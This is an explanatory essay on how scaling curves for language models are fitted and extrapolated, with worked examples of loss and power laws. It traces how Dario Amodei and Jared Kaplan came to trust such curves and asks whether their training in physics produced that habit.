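# Physics-trained AI lab leaders and the extrapolation of scaling trends

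## What does extrapolating a scaling curve claim?

Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan are co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Amodei, the chief executive, has a doctorate in biophysics, and Kaplan, the chief science officer, has one in physics. Both are known for forecasting AI progress by fitting curves to past results and extending them. Their forecasts matter because AI companies rely partly on such curves to decide how much to spend on training, and because OpenAI and Anthropic now discuss limits on AI development in terms of these curves.

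A scaling curve relates an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it, mainly compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training. Someone who extends the curve may be making a claim about loss (the model's prediction errors will keep shrinking as compute grows), a claim about capability (the model will be able to do more as those errors shrink), or a dated forecast (a stated ability will arrive by a stated time). Each claim after the first requires the previous one to hold, along with further assumptions. Evidence for the claim about loss is the easiest to get, and people often use it to support the other two.

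### Loss, worked by hand

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually follow. Loss measures how far the model falls short of giving those tokens full probability.

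*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "really" a probability of 0.10 after "I", "like" 0.40 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 2.30, 0.92 and 3.91. Their average, 2.38, is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 10.8, so the model's average uncertainty is about that of a choice among eleven equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "chocolate" 0.04 would have a loss of 2.15, and one that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

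The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 are much lower than this, between roughly 0.7 and 0.9 for its recent models, partly because the test text is computer code, which is more predictable than conversation. A loss of 0.9 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 41 percent, and a loss of 0.7 means about 50 percent. ("Typically" is the geometric mean here.)

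A loss figure means little unless you know which text it was measured on and which tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, was used. If one tokenizer splits a long word in two, the second half is usually easy to guess, so the average loss per token falls even though the model has learned nothing more. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) argues that this skews per-token comparisons between companies, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI and its models therefore look better than they should.

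### Why the line is straight, and what it costs

A power law is a relation of the form L = a·C^(−α). Here L is loss, C is compute, a is a constant and α, the exponent, sets how steeply loss falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log a − α·log C,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. That is why researchers draw these charts with logarithmic axes, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples: the step from 10 to 100 is as wide as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. A ruler laid along the points then gives a forecast for a model that nobody has trained.

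The slope is very shallow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which Amodei co-wrote, puts the exponent for compute at about 0.050. At that exponent, ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11 percent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.891), and doubling the compute cuts it by 3.4 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. In *Lecture 20*, an MIT class on scaling laws, Isola (2024) makes the general point that with exponents this small, a slight improvement may take ten times the data or parameters.

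The million figure is also sensitive to the exponent. The same 2020 paper gives an exponent of 0.057 for training runs that had not been tuned for the most efficient batch size (the amount of text a model processes between adjustments). With that exponent, halving the loss takes about 190,000 times the compute instead of a million. The difference between the two exponents would be negligible over a short extrapolation, but over one this long it changes the compute required by a factor of about five.

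No power law of this simple form can hold forever, because it heads towards zero and text is partly unpredictable. Even a reader who knew everything about English could not be sure that the next word was "chocolate". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, therefore writes the law with a floor:

L = L∞ + A·C^(−α).

L∞ is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes. Suppose the loss is 2.0, of which 1.0 is irreducible. With the same exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the total from 2.0 to 1.89, a cut of 5 percent instead of the 11 percent under the simple law. No finite amount of compute would halve the total. On logarithmic axes, the line for total loss flattens as it nears L∞, and only the line for the excess, L − L∞, stays straight.

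The two formulas look nearly alike when a model is still far above the floor, which makes it hard for a forecaster to tell which one applies. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data but said it had to come eventually. According to Epoch AI's *scaling laws literature review*, test loss across a wide range of systems starts at the level of random guessing, then follows a power law, and finally plateaus. Epoch AI also cites 2022 work that found breaks in such curves are hard to predict from smaller-scale data. A straight run of points is therefore decent evidence that the line will continue for the next stretch, but weak evidence about where it ends.

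The fitted line also applies only to a particular recipe, meaning a kind of model, a source of data and a rule for dividing compute between the size of the model and the amount of training text. Changing the recipe moves the line. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" rule, which called for smaller models and more text than the 2020 paper had recommended. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the switch was equivalent to using 1.75 times as much compute for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4 times as much for one the size of Google's PaLM. A developer who adopts a better recipe gets a lower loss than the old line predicts.

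### From loss to capability

Even if a scaling curve predicts the next model's loss correctly, we can't read from it what the model will be able to do, which is what buyers care about. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it would be important to check whether lower loss brings better performance on useful tasks. They borrowed a slogan from physics, "more is different", for the possibility that a smooth curve might hide abrupt changes in ability.

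Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are routine, so a model that learns to find the one decisive step in a proof may barely lower it. A small fall in loss can also be a large share of the improvement still possible. If the irreducible loss is 1.7, a model that improves from 2.0 to 1.9 has cut its loss by 5 percent but closed a third of the gap to the lowest possible loss. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar point about text with added noise, where a small fall towards the irreducible loss could represent a large gain in quality. Diminishing returns in loss therefore need not mean either diminishing or increasing returns in ability.

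Researchers can predict some test scores. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used small models to forecast how two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, would score on eight standard tests. On four tests the forecasts came within 2 percentage points. On the other four they missed by 6.9 points on average, and scores on those tests also fluctuated between neighbouring checkpoints of a single training run. These are respectable forecasts, but they cover existing tests and models built with a known recipe. Predicting new capabilities is harder. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 but admits to not knowing what they will be.

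Pretraining loss also does not depend on reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good answers or completed work. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and describes RL as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Raschka instead holds that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model use it.

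Models with roughly the same pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3, which was trained to reason at length before answering. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the gain came from RL. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) looks for the same effect in models whose parameters are public. Among those trained to reason, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies neatly to the closed companies, but if it is even roughly right, a good part of recent progress would not show up on a loss curve.

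A scaling law is a fitted formula, and a single well-run experiment can show that it has failed. The scaling hypothesis is the much wider claim that more compute and data, used with known methods, will yield general intelligence. The hypothesis could be false even if the law held perfectly, because lower loss might stop bringing the abilities that matter. Pretraining loss could also flatten while RL continued to improve capability, and whether that would vindicate the hypothesis depends on whether RL counts as a "known method". Pachocki's essay comes close to linking the law to the hypothesis by claiming that training a predictor on a very large corpus produces the intelligence, and that other techniques mostly harness it. A scaling curve alone cannot establish that claim about where intelligence comes from.

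### From capability to a date

A dated forecast also depends on conditions outside the laboratory. For example, a forecaster might start from a model with a loss of 2.0 and predict that, within three years, some model will repair most faults in a large program unaided.

The scaling law only relates compute to loss. If we ignore the floor and use an exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.6 takes (2.0/1.6)^20, or about 87 times the compute. The forecaster must then assume that the ability appears at a loss of 1.6, which doesn't follow from the law. To get a date, the forecaster also needs to know how fast compute will grow, which depends on how much companies spend and how much arithmetic their chips do per dollar. Suppose spending doubles every year and arithmetic per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 a year.

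Better methods and data do some of the work that extra compute would otherwise do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public recipe and each year's public text. They found that between 2019 and 2025 better data saved a factor of 12 in compute and better models a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, that is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. (They judged the models by test scores, because losses are not comparable across different training texts, so putting their figure into a formula for loss is itself a leap.)

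Multiplying the three rates gives 5.3-fold annual growth in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better methods and data. The table shows how the date changes if one or more of the assumptions do not hold.

| Assumption | Effective compute needed | Growth per year | Years to reach a loss of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything continues | 87 times | 5.3-fold | 2.7 |
| Spending stops growing | 87 times | 2.7-fold | 4.6 |
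| Spending, methods and data all stop improving | 87 times | 1.4-fold | 13 |
| Growth continues, but text runs short and the exponent falls to 0.03 | 1,700 times | 5.3-fold | 4.5 |

The last row uses the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues worked out for training limited by the supply of data. The first three rows assume that the same scaling law holds exactly, yet their forecasts range from under three years to thirteen. Whether a forecast date proves correct is therefore poor evidence for or against a scaling law, since errors in the other assumptions can make the date wrong or cancel each other out.

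Many forecasters skip these steps and plot performance directly against release date. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts test scores from training compute in some forecasts and from release date in others. Using dates is convenient because they are public, while compute budgets often are not, but the resulting slope combines the effects of spending, chips, data and methods.

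Such a slope can change, as it did for OpenAI's models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight segments to OpenAI's loss figures by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, so a forecast made by extending the older line at the end of 2025 would have been badly wrong within months. A further fall of 0.2 would take nine years at the older rate and about fifteen months at the newer one.

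The bend may not mean that the scaling law changed. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of compute available. gw reconstructs this from public remarks and offers it only as the default explanation until someone finds a better one. If it is right, loss could have followed the same curve against effective compute throughout, with OpenAI moving along it slowly and then fast. OpenAI's chart can't show whether the scaling law changed, because its horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka asked for the same plot with training compute on that axis.

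## How did Amodei and Kaplan come to trust scaling curves?

Amodei saw the same pattern in one AI system after another for about three years before he claimed it was general. Kaplan came to AI later and looked for formulas that would describe such patterns exactly. Most of this history comes from interviews the two men gave between 2023 and 2026, when scaling had already made Anthropic a leading AI company. People tend to remember the hunches that proved right, and some of the dates in these interviews conflict. A few papers and remarks from the time of the events provide a partial check.

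### Amodei before AI

Amodei told the investor Anjney Midha in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) that he studied physics as an undergraduate because he wanted to understand the universe. Near the end of his degree, he looked closely at Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He also read Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who extended such trends to predict machines as intelligent as people. Amodei recalled feeling that "there was something there", but he didn't know how to work on it. A month earlier, though, he had said in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* that in 2005 human-level AI looked far away and existing systems were nowhere close. He had seen extrapolated curves about a decade before he worked on AI, but they did not draw him into the field.

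Amodei went into biology instead. He told Midha that neuroscience was the closest thing to an intelligence that he could study. A profile by the newsletter Big Technology (2025) gives a different reason, that his father died of a rare illness in 2006 and Amodei moved from theoretical physics to biology to work on human disease. Both reasons may be true. For his doctorate at Princeton he studied the retina, where he could record from a whole population of nerve cells and try to work out what each was doing. He disliked the existing instruments, so he co-invented a better sensor.

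As a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, Amodei studied proteins in and around tumours and came to think that the complexity of biology was "beyond human scale". He thought understanding it would take hundreds or thousands of researchers, and AI seemed to him the only technology that could do their work. AlexNet, a neural network that beat its rivals at recognising images in 2012, had already given him some evidence that AI worked. In November 2014 he joined a group under Andrew Ng at the Chinese search company Baidu.

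### Speech recognition at Baidu

Baidu wanted the best speech recognition system its researchers could build, and it gave them plenty of data and computing power. Amodei told Patel he was lucky to get the assignment, because a postdoc has to come up with something clever and new, but at Baidu he could try the simplest experiments. He added layers to the neural network, gave it more data and trained it for longer. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from late 2024, he describes these as "independent dials" and says the models kept improving as he turned them up. He calls it "beginner's luck" and admits he "didn't measure things precisely in those days".

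But his team did take measurements. In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) trained one network on random samples of a 12,000-hour collection of English speech. (They listed themselves alphabetically, so Amodei's name coming first doesn't indicate his share of the work.) For each sample, they recorded the word error rate, roughly the percentage of words the system got wrong, on ordinary and noisy recordings.

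| Hours of training speech | Word error rate, ordinary recordings | Word error rate, noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23 | 50.97 |
| 1,200 | 13.80 | 22.99 |
| 2,400 | 11.65 | 20.41 |
| 6,000 | 9.51 | 15.90 |
| 12,000 | 8.46 | 13.59 |

The team called this a power law, with errors falling by about 40 percent for every tenfold increase in data, and inferred that more labelled speech would keep improving the system. They were already extrapolating from a scaling trend more than four years before the 2020 scaling paper.

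But the points do not quite lie on a straight line. On ordinary recordings, the first tenfold increase in data cut errors by 53 percent and the second by 39 percent. If the second step had matched the first, the last row would show 6.5 percent instead of 8.46. A power law with a floor, the second formula in the previous section, fits much better. If it is made to pass through the figures for 120, 1,200 and 12,000 hours, its floor is about 5.6 percent, and it gives 11.6 and 9.5 percent for the two rows in between, almost exactly what the team measured. The noisy recordings fit less well. With a hundred times more speech, the error rate would be about 3 percent under the 40 percent rule and about 6 percent under the formula with a floor.

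Such a floor would be a limit of this 68-million-parameter network, not of speech recognition in general. When Amodei and colleagues used all the data and enlarged a related network from 18 million to 100 million parameters, its error rate on ordinary recordings fell from 10.59 to 7.78 percent. So a bigger model could help where more data had begun to help less. Amodei later compared scaling to a chemical reaction, which stops if you add only one ingredient and the others run out. The 2015 figures fit that picture better than they fit a single straight line.

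Two of Amodei's co-authors also saw this. Adam Coates told Y Combinator (2017) that the Baidu researchers had started from the hypothesis that a lack of scale was holding speech recognition back. He said this before OpenAI had released any GPT model, so hindsight about language models can't have influenced the remark. Greg Diamos told Big Technology that scaling was "the most significant discovery I've seen in my life". Amodei himself at first thought the pattern was peculiar to speech recognition and assumed that the experts who expected to need new algorithms knew better.

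### From speech to a general hypothesis

Just before OpenAI was founded in late 2015, Amodei met Ilya Sutskever, a future co-founder. Sutskever told him that "the models, they just want to learn", a remark Amodei likens to a Zen koan. He takes it to mean that if researchers supply good data and a large enough network, and avoid numerical mistakes in training, the network will improve without a clever new method. He also learned from the remark that another researcher had seen the pattern outside speech.

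After ten months at Google, Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016. He told Patel that he saw the same pattern there in systems that learned to play the video game Dota 2, and again in robotics. Many people considered robotics a counterexample because progress was slow. Amodei answered that robot data were scarce, but that the pattern held within the data available. This distinction is reasonable but risky to rely on, because almost any disappointing result can be blamed on a shortage of something.

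Patel asked Amodei why he had generalised when others with similar evidence had not. Amodei said he didn't know. He suggested that other researchers were concentrating on the problem in front of them and not looking across problems, but he also said that his own obsession with scaling "may just have been random".

Language gave Amodei a task with no obvious limit. A model that has to continue the text "two plus two equals" must be able to add. If Mary leaves an object in a room in a story and Chuck removes it while she is away, the model has to work out what Mary believes to predict what she does next. Text was also far more plentiful than robot data. GPT-1, a small language model by his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford, convinced Amodei that a good language model was "halfway to everywhere". Radford had trained GPT-1 to predict text, then got it to perform quite different tasks with a little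 further training.

Around this time he wrote an internal memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In a second interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei* of February 2026, he summarised its argument as the claim that clever techniques matter very little and a few basic things matter a great deal. He thought he had listed seven:

1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which must cover a broad range
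4. the length of training
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next word or reaching a goal for a reward
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable so that training doesn't break down

Amodei dates the memo to 2017 but also says that GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, had just come out. Both statements could be right if he means that he had seen GPT-1's results internally, since he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he first saw them in 2017. But he was describing from memory a document that was about nine years old.

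As he describes it, the memo set out a scaling hypothesis rather than a scaling law, because it listed the factors behind progress but gave no exponent. A developer can simply increase compute, data and training time. The other items are conditions that must hold for those increases to work. Including them makes the hypothesis more believable than "just add compute", but also harder to refute, because a believer can always blame a failed training run on the data or the numerics.

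### Kaplan's question

Kaplan had a much longer career in physics than Amodei. The Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD* lists a bachelor's degree in physics and mathematics from Stanford, a Harvard doctorate in high-energy physics and 15 years as an academic theorist. He became a professor at Johns Hopkins University. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a talk to young founders, Kaplan (2025) says he chose physics because his mother was a science fiction writer and he wanted to find out whether anyone could build a faster-than-light drive. He moved between particle physics, cosmology and string theory, and grew bored and frustrated with the pace of progress.

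Kaplan was slow to believe friends who told him that AI was becoming important. He remembered AI from his student days as support vector machines, a method for sorting data into classes, which had not excited him. Amodei also cites this method as a reason AI had seemed dull to him. In a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders that the company published, Amodei recalls that he never explicitly pitched AI to Kaplan but kept showing him results from different models to make the point that the methods were general, and Kaplan eventually agreed. Kaplan's first evidence for scaling thus came from Amodei, a friend who already believed in it.

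Kaplan then asked what he calls "the dumbest possible question". People in the 2010s were saying that big data mattered, so he wanted to know how big the data should be and how much it helped. Researchers had noticed that larger models did better, so he asked by how much. When an interviewer at the same event asked what his training in physics had contributed, he said it was useful to look for the largest trends and then make them as precise as possible. When brilliant AI researchers told him that learning converged exponentially, he would ask "are you sure it's an exponential?" and whether it might instead be a power law or quadratic.

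The answer greatly affects a forecast. Suppose a system's error rate is 10 percent with one unit of data and 5 percent with two. If the decline is exponential, each further unit halves the error, and ten units reduce it to about 0.02 percent. If it is a power law, the error halves only when the data double, and ten units leave it at 1 percent. Both curves fit the first two measurements, but their predictions for ten units differ about fiftyfold. Someone who says "exponentially" when the curve is a power law will badly underestimate how much data the next improvement requires.

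Precise measurement was also commercially useful. Kaplan calls a better slope the "holy grail", because a developer with a steeper curve gains more from each addition of compute than its competitors do. To tell whether a new method has improved the slope, a developer must first measure the old one. Kaplan said naive questions had got him further than the fancy techniques of his former field. He had found it somewhat useful to treat a very large network as if it were infinitely large, an approximation familiar in physics and mathematics.

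Kaplan now uses scaling laws mostly to "diagnose whether AI training is broken". When results fall short of the predicted trend, he first suspects a mistake, for instance in the network's design or the precision of the arithmetic. He says that over the previous five years, when scaling seemed to fail, the training repeatedly turned out to be at fault. His rule is sensible given that experience, but it means he would need a lot of evidence to accept that a scaling law had really stopped holding, as he says himself.

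### The gradient noise scale

Amodei and Kaplan combined their approaches in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, December 2018). Kaplan listed both Johns Hopkins and OpenAI as his affiliations. The paper concerns a practical limit on scaling. A developer with ten times as many chips can train ten times faster only if the chips can usefully share the work, and in 2018 nobody had a good way to predict how many chips could do so.

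At each step of training the computer takes a batch of examples and works out the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters so that the loss falls. An average over a small batch gives a noisy estimate of the true gradient. A larger batch gives a better estimate, and many chips can process its parts at the same time. Beyond some size, however, the estimate is already good and extra examples add almost nothing. McCandlish and colleagues derived a formula for the best improvement in loss from a single step with a batch of B examples:

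ΔL(B) = ΔL_max / (1 + N/B).

ΔL_max is the improvement a noiseless gradient would give, and N is the gradient noise scale. A batch one tenth the size of N achieves 9 percent of ΔL_max, a batch of size N achieves half, and a batch ten times larger than N achieves 91 percent. Increasing the batch from N/10 to N therefore makes each step 5.5 times more productive for ten times the work. Another tenfold increase, to 10N, makes each step only 1.8 times more productive.

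A simplified form of N is easy to estimate. It is the total variance of the gradient across examples, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. When the gradients of different examples point in very different directions, N is large and big batches help.

The same reasoning gives a trade-off for a whole training run:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1,

where S is the number of steps, E is the number of examples processed and the minimums are the lowest values that could reach the same performance. A developer who accepts twice the minimum number of steps needs twice the minimum number of examples. Cutting the steps to 1.1 times their minimum raises the examples to 11 times theirs.

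McCandlish and colleagues conceded that the derivation involved "many unfounded assumptions". They expected little from more theory and turned to experiments, on tasks from recognising handwritten digits to playing Dota 2. For most tasks they trained models at many batch sizes, tuned each one separately, and compared the largest efficient batch with the noise scale. The OpenAI Dota team, which included Jakub Pachocki, made the Dota 2 measurements.

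The useful batch size ranged from about 20 examples to more than 10 million, and the noise scale generally predicted it to within a factor of about ten. For a language model, it predicted 150,000 tokens, and the measured value was 100,000. For a simplified, one-against-one version of Dota, it predicted 300,000 frames of play, and the measured value was 3 million. The least accurate prediction was for a small image-compressing network, at 2 against a measured 40. They could not explain why the predictions were too high for some tasks and too low for others. The noise scale is a rule of thumb, far less exact than the loss curves that followed.

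The results were encouraging for anyone hoping to scale. The noise scale grew during training as the loss fell, and it was larger for harder tasks. It was roughly a thousand times larger for Dota than for simple Atari games, yet training a Dota agent took far fewer than a thousand times as many steps. McCandlish and colleagues suggested that much of the extra compute needed for more powerful models could therefore run in parallel. They said their larger aim was to understand how learning scales with compute and data, and they credited a 2017 paper by other researchers with studying the same question for model size.

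### How sure were they in 2019?

In 2019 Kaplan wrote lecture notes, *Notes on Contemporary Machine Learning for Physicists*, for people who shared his background. He advised readers who found the subject confusing or full of jargon to remember that "it's really just curve fitting" with a very large number of parameters. The notes show that he thought machine learning was simpler than its vocabulary suggested even before the success of scaling made him well known.

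Amodei's recollections of that year are harder to reconcile. He told Midha that the decisive moment for him was GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Given five English sentences with their French translations, it would try to translate a sixth and do it terribly. Where some people saw a bad translator, Amodei and his colleagues saw a model that had picked up the task from the pattern alone, and he remembers thinking that with more scale "it just absolutely has to work". Yet in 2026 he told Patel that when he first saw the scaling in 2019 he wasn't sure, and that it was "a 50/50 thing".

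Amodei may have had different claims in mind. He gave the even odds when discussing whether AI would reach what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", which he now gives a 90 percent chance of happening within ten years. Someone could be confident in 2019 that larger language models would improve and still doubt that they would get that far. If he did put the chance at 50 percent at the time, he thought the outcome much more likely than anyone else did, but he was not confident of it.

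## Did training in physics produce the habit?

Midha, Patel and the interviewer at Y Combinator all asked Amodei or Kaplan what physics had done for them. The causal claim behind the question is that the two men would have been less likely to fit curves to AI progress and extend them if they had trained in computer science or economics but had the same friends, employers and computers. Applied to a whole population, the claim is that people with physics training extrapolate more often than otherwise similar people without it.

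The "habit" could mean believing that bigger models will keep getting better, measuring the improvement, or extending the trend far beyond the data. A researcher can do one of these without the others, for example by believing in continued improvement without measuring anything, or by carefully fitting a formula but refusing to trust it beyond the data. Physics training might have encouraged any of the three.

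### What the physicists say

Kaplan gives the clearest testimony that it did. He says physicists are trained to ask the kind of naive question that led him to scaling laws. He also says that a relation that has held over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) will probably keep holding for a long time. He applies the same rule outside AI and calls long-run trends such as economic growth "really reliable indicators of the future".

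In Nature and Science Podcast's *Looking Back at AI Scaling with Anthropic Co-Founder Jared Kaplan* (2023), Kaplan explains why a physicist might expect a simple law. A gas contains so many molecules that their individual motions average out, leaving a stable relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Kaplan thinks neural networks and their training data are large enough for something similar to happen. He says that looking for a formula that links performance to size is "very much the way that a physicist would think about a system".

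Training in physics could plausibly have produced the habit. The gas law works for both a balloon and a lecture hall, so someone who sees a neural network as a kind of gas has a reason to expect the same formula to hold at a much larger scale, while a programmer who sees it as software has no such reason.

Dan Roberts, a theoretical physicist who moved to OpenAI, wrote a book with Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin that applies the methods of statistical physics to deep networks, treating the weights like molecules and the network's behaviour like temperature or pressure. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, he says that physicists are used to a tight loop between theory and experiment, and that deep learning allows the same loop because experiments are easy to run. But when the interviewer asked whether the number of physicists in AI was due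 to coincidence, herd behaviour or a real fit, he said it was all three. He also said that physicists who leave academia used to go into quantitative finance and then data science, so AI may simply be the latest field they move into.

Amodei offers much less support. Patel asked him which ways of thinking had carried over from physics and suggested "effective theory", a description that works at one scale while leaving out finer detail. Amodei replied that physicists "learn things really fast". He explained this more fully in his conversation with Midha, saying that people need years of accumulated knowledge to contribute to a field like biology, but that in a young, fast-moving field talented generalists often beat the experts, and prior knowledge can even be a disadvantage. Physicists were one group with a lot of raw talent and little experience of AI.

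On that account, Anthropic could have recruited just as well from any other pool of gifted outsiders. The account also concerns only hiring, not power laws. Amodei told Patel that loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, "which you don't see outside of physics". But he did not say that physics had led him to look for such regularity, and he thought his obsession with scaling might have been random.

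Neither man's account of this is reliable, because people are poor judges of where their own habits came from. Kaplan also qualified his claim, saying that he had not literally applied quantum field theory to AI and that research into how models work inside is more like biology or neuroscience than physics. He credits physics with giving him a taste for big trends and exact formulas, which a statistician or an engineer could also have.

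### Learning curves at Bell Labs, 1993

Older evidence avoids the problem of hindsight. In 1993, when Amodei was about ten, five researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories were fitting power laws to the errors of neural networks and extending them to larger training sets. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues wanted to choose between classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as handwritten digits. Training every candidate on the full database would have taken too much computer time, but choosing the best on a small sample was risky because a classifier that is ahead with 10,000 examples may fall behind with 15,000.

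Their solution was to model two errors. The test error, on examples the classifier has not seen, falls towards a floor as the training set grows. The training error, on the examples it has learned from, rises towards the same floor, because a larger set is harder to fit:

E_test = a + b/l^α and E_train = a − b/l^α,

where l is the number of training examples, a is the floor, and b and α set the size and speed of the change. Adding the two gives 2a, which does not depend on l. Subtracting them gives 2b/l^α, which has no floor in it and is therefore a straight line on logarithmic axes.

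In an invented example, a classifier has a test error of 8 percent and a training error of 2 percent after 1,000 examples, and 6.5 and 3.5 percent after 4,000. The two errors add up to 10 both times, so the floor is half that, 5 percent. The difference between them has fallen from 6 to 3 with four times the data, so α is ½. With 16,000 examples the difference should be 1.5, which puts the test error at 5.75 percent. A straight line through the two test errors on a log-log plot would give 5.3 percent, and with more data it would predict an error below the floor. The Baidu team in 2015 fitted a plain power law to points that were already flattening, so this older method was in one respect more careful.

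Cortes and colleagues then used the method to decide whether their modified version of LeNet, a well-known network for reading handwritten digits, was worth three weeks of training on all 60,000 examples. From measurements on three smaller training sets, they predicted that its test error would be less than half that of the old network. They ran the full training, and the result agreed well with the prediction.

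They also had support from physics. Theorists had used statistical mechanics, the theory behind the gas law, to derive learning curves for simple classifiers, and the curves followed power laws with exponents between ½ and 1. The measurements at Bell Labs agreed, but Cortes and colleagues also saw that learning was slower on harder tasks, which no existing theory explained.

That theory does not carry over to modern deep learning. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, measured learning curves for six kinds of deep network and again found power laws, but with exponents usually between 0.07 and 0.35. Ten times the data removes 68 percent of the error above the floor if the exponent is ½, but only 15 percent if it is 0.07. The theory from physics gave the right shape of curve but badly overestimated its steepness, so researchers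 had to measure the exponents.

The Bell Labs authors mostly came from physics. Larry Jackel, who headed the group, has a doctorate in experimental physics and wrote his thesis on superconducting electronics, according to NVIDIA's *Larry Jackel*. Sara Solla also has a doctorate in physics, and the Simons Foundation's *Sara Solla* says that she trained in statistical physics and the renormalization group, a technique for studying how a system looks at different scales. For his doctorate, John Denker studied hydrogen gas a few thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, as he recounts in *About the Author*. Corinna Cortes took a master's degree in physics before her doctorate in computer science. Vladimir Vapnik, the fifth author, was a mathematician and statistician.

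Four out of five is weaker support than it looks, because a group led by a physicist, at a time when physicists were moving into the field, would have had physicists on many of its papers whatever the topic. Cortes told the computing society ACM (2023) that in the late 1980s physicists were entering neural networks from the theory of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. Her adviser, the physicist John Hertz, introduced her to neural networks and arranged her first summer at Bell Labs. To show that physics mattered, one would need to find fewer physicists on the group's papers that did not extrapolate.

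The paper also extrapolated only a modest distance. The researchers had already trained the new network on 12,000 examples, so their final prediction reached no more than five times beyond the data. They used the curve to budget computer time and drew no conclusion about general intelligence.

### Extrapolators and doubters

If training in physics produced the habit, physicists should be more common among the people who extrapolated scaling trends than among those who doubted the trends would continue. The table sorts some prominent people by their training and by the view of scaling they are known for.

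| | Expected scaling to keep working | Doubted that scaling would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Physics training** | Dario Amodei (biophysics), Jared Kaplan (physics), Sam McCandlish (physics) | Dan Roberts (physics), David Deutsch (physics), Sabine Hossenfelder (physics), Sauro Succi (plasma physics) |
| **No physics degree** | Ilya Sutskever (computer science), Ray Kurzweil (computer science), Shane Legg (computer science), Joel Hestness (computer science), Leopold Aschenbrenner (economics and statistics), Jack Clark (a former journalist) | Gary Marcus (cognitive science), Yann LeCun (engineering and computer science) |

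Every box of the table has people in it, so physics training is neither necessary for the habit nor enough to produce it. The table can't show whether physics training makes the habit more likely, because it lists famous people, not a random sample, and a different choice of names would change the balance.

Several people without physics degrees extrapolated scaling trends before the physicists did, which complicates the claim that physics training produced the habit. Amodei told Patel that Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was "maybe the first person who really knew" that scale could produce intelligence, and that Kurzweil may have known it earlier in a vague way. Hestness and colleagues published their power laws more than two years before Kaplan's 2020 paper. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who also lacks a physics degree, based a widely read 2024 essay on extending trends in effective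 compute, a very clear example of the habit.

Clark is the most useful case because he co-founded Anthropic. In the conversation that Anthropic published, he recalls plotting how results on ImageNet, an image recognition test, changed over time when he was a reporter in 2014. He tried to sell stories about the trend, and people thought he was "completely mad". He drew the same kind of chart as his future colleagues, at about the time Amodei was starting at Baidu.

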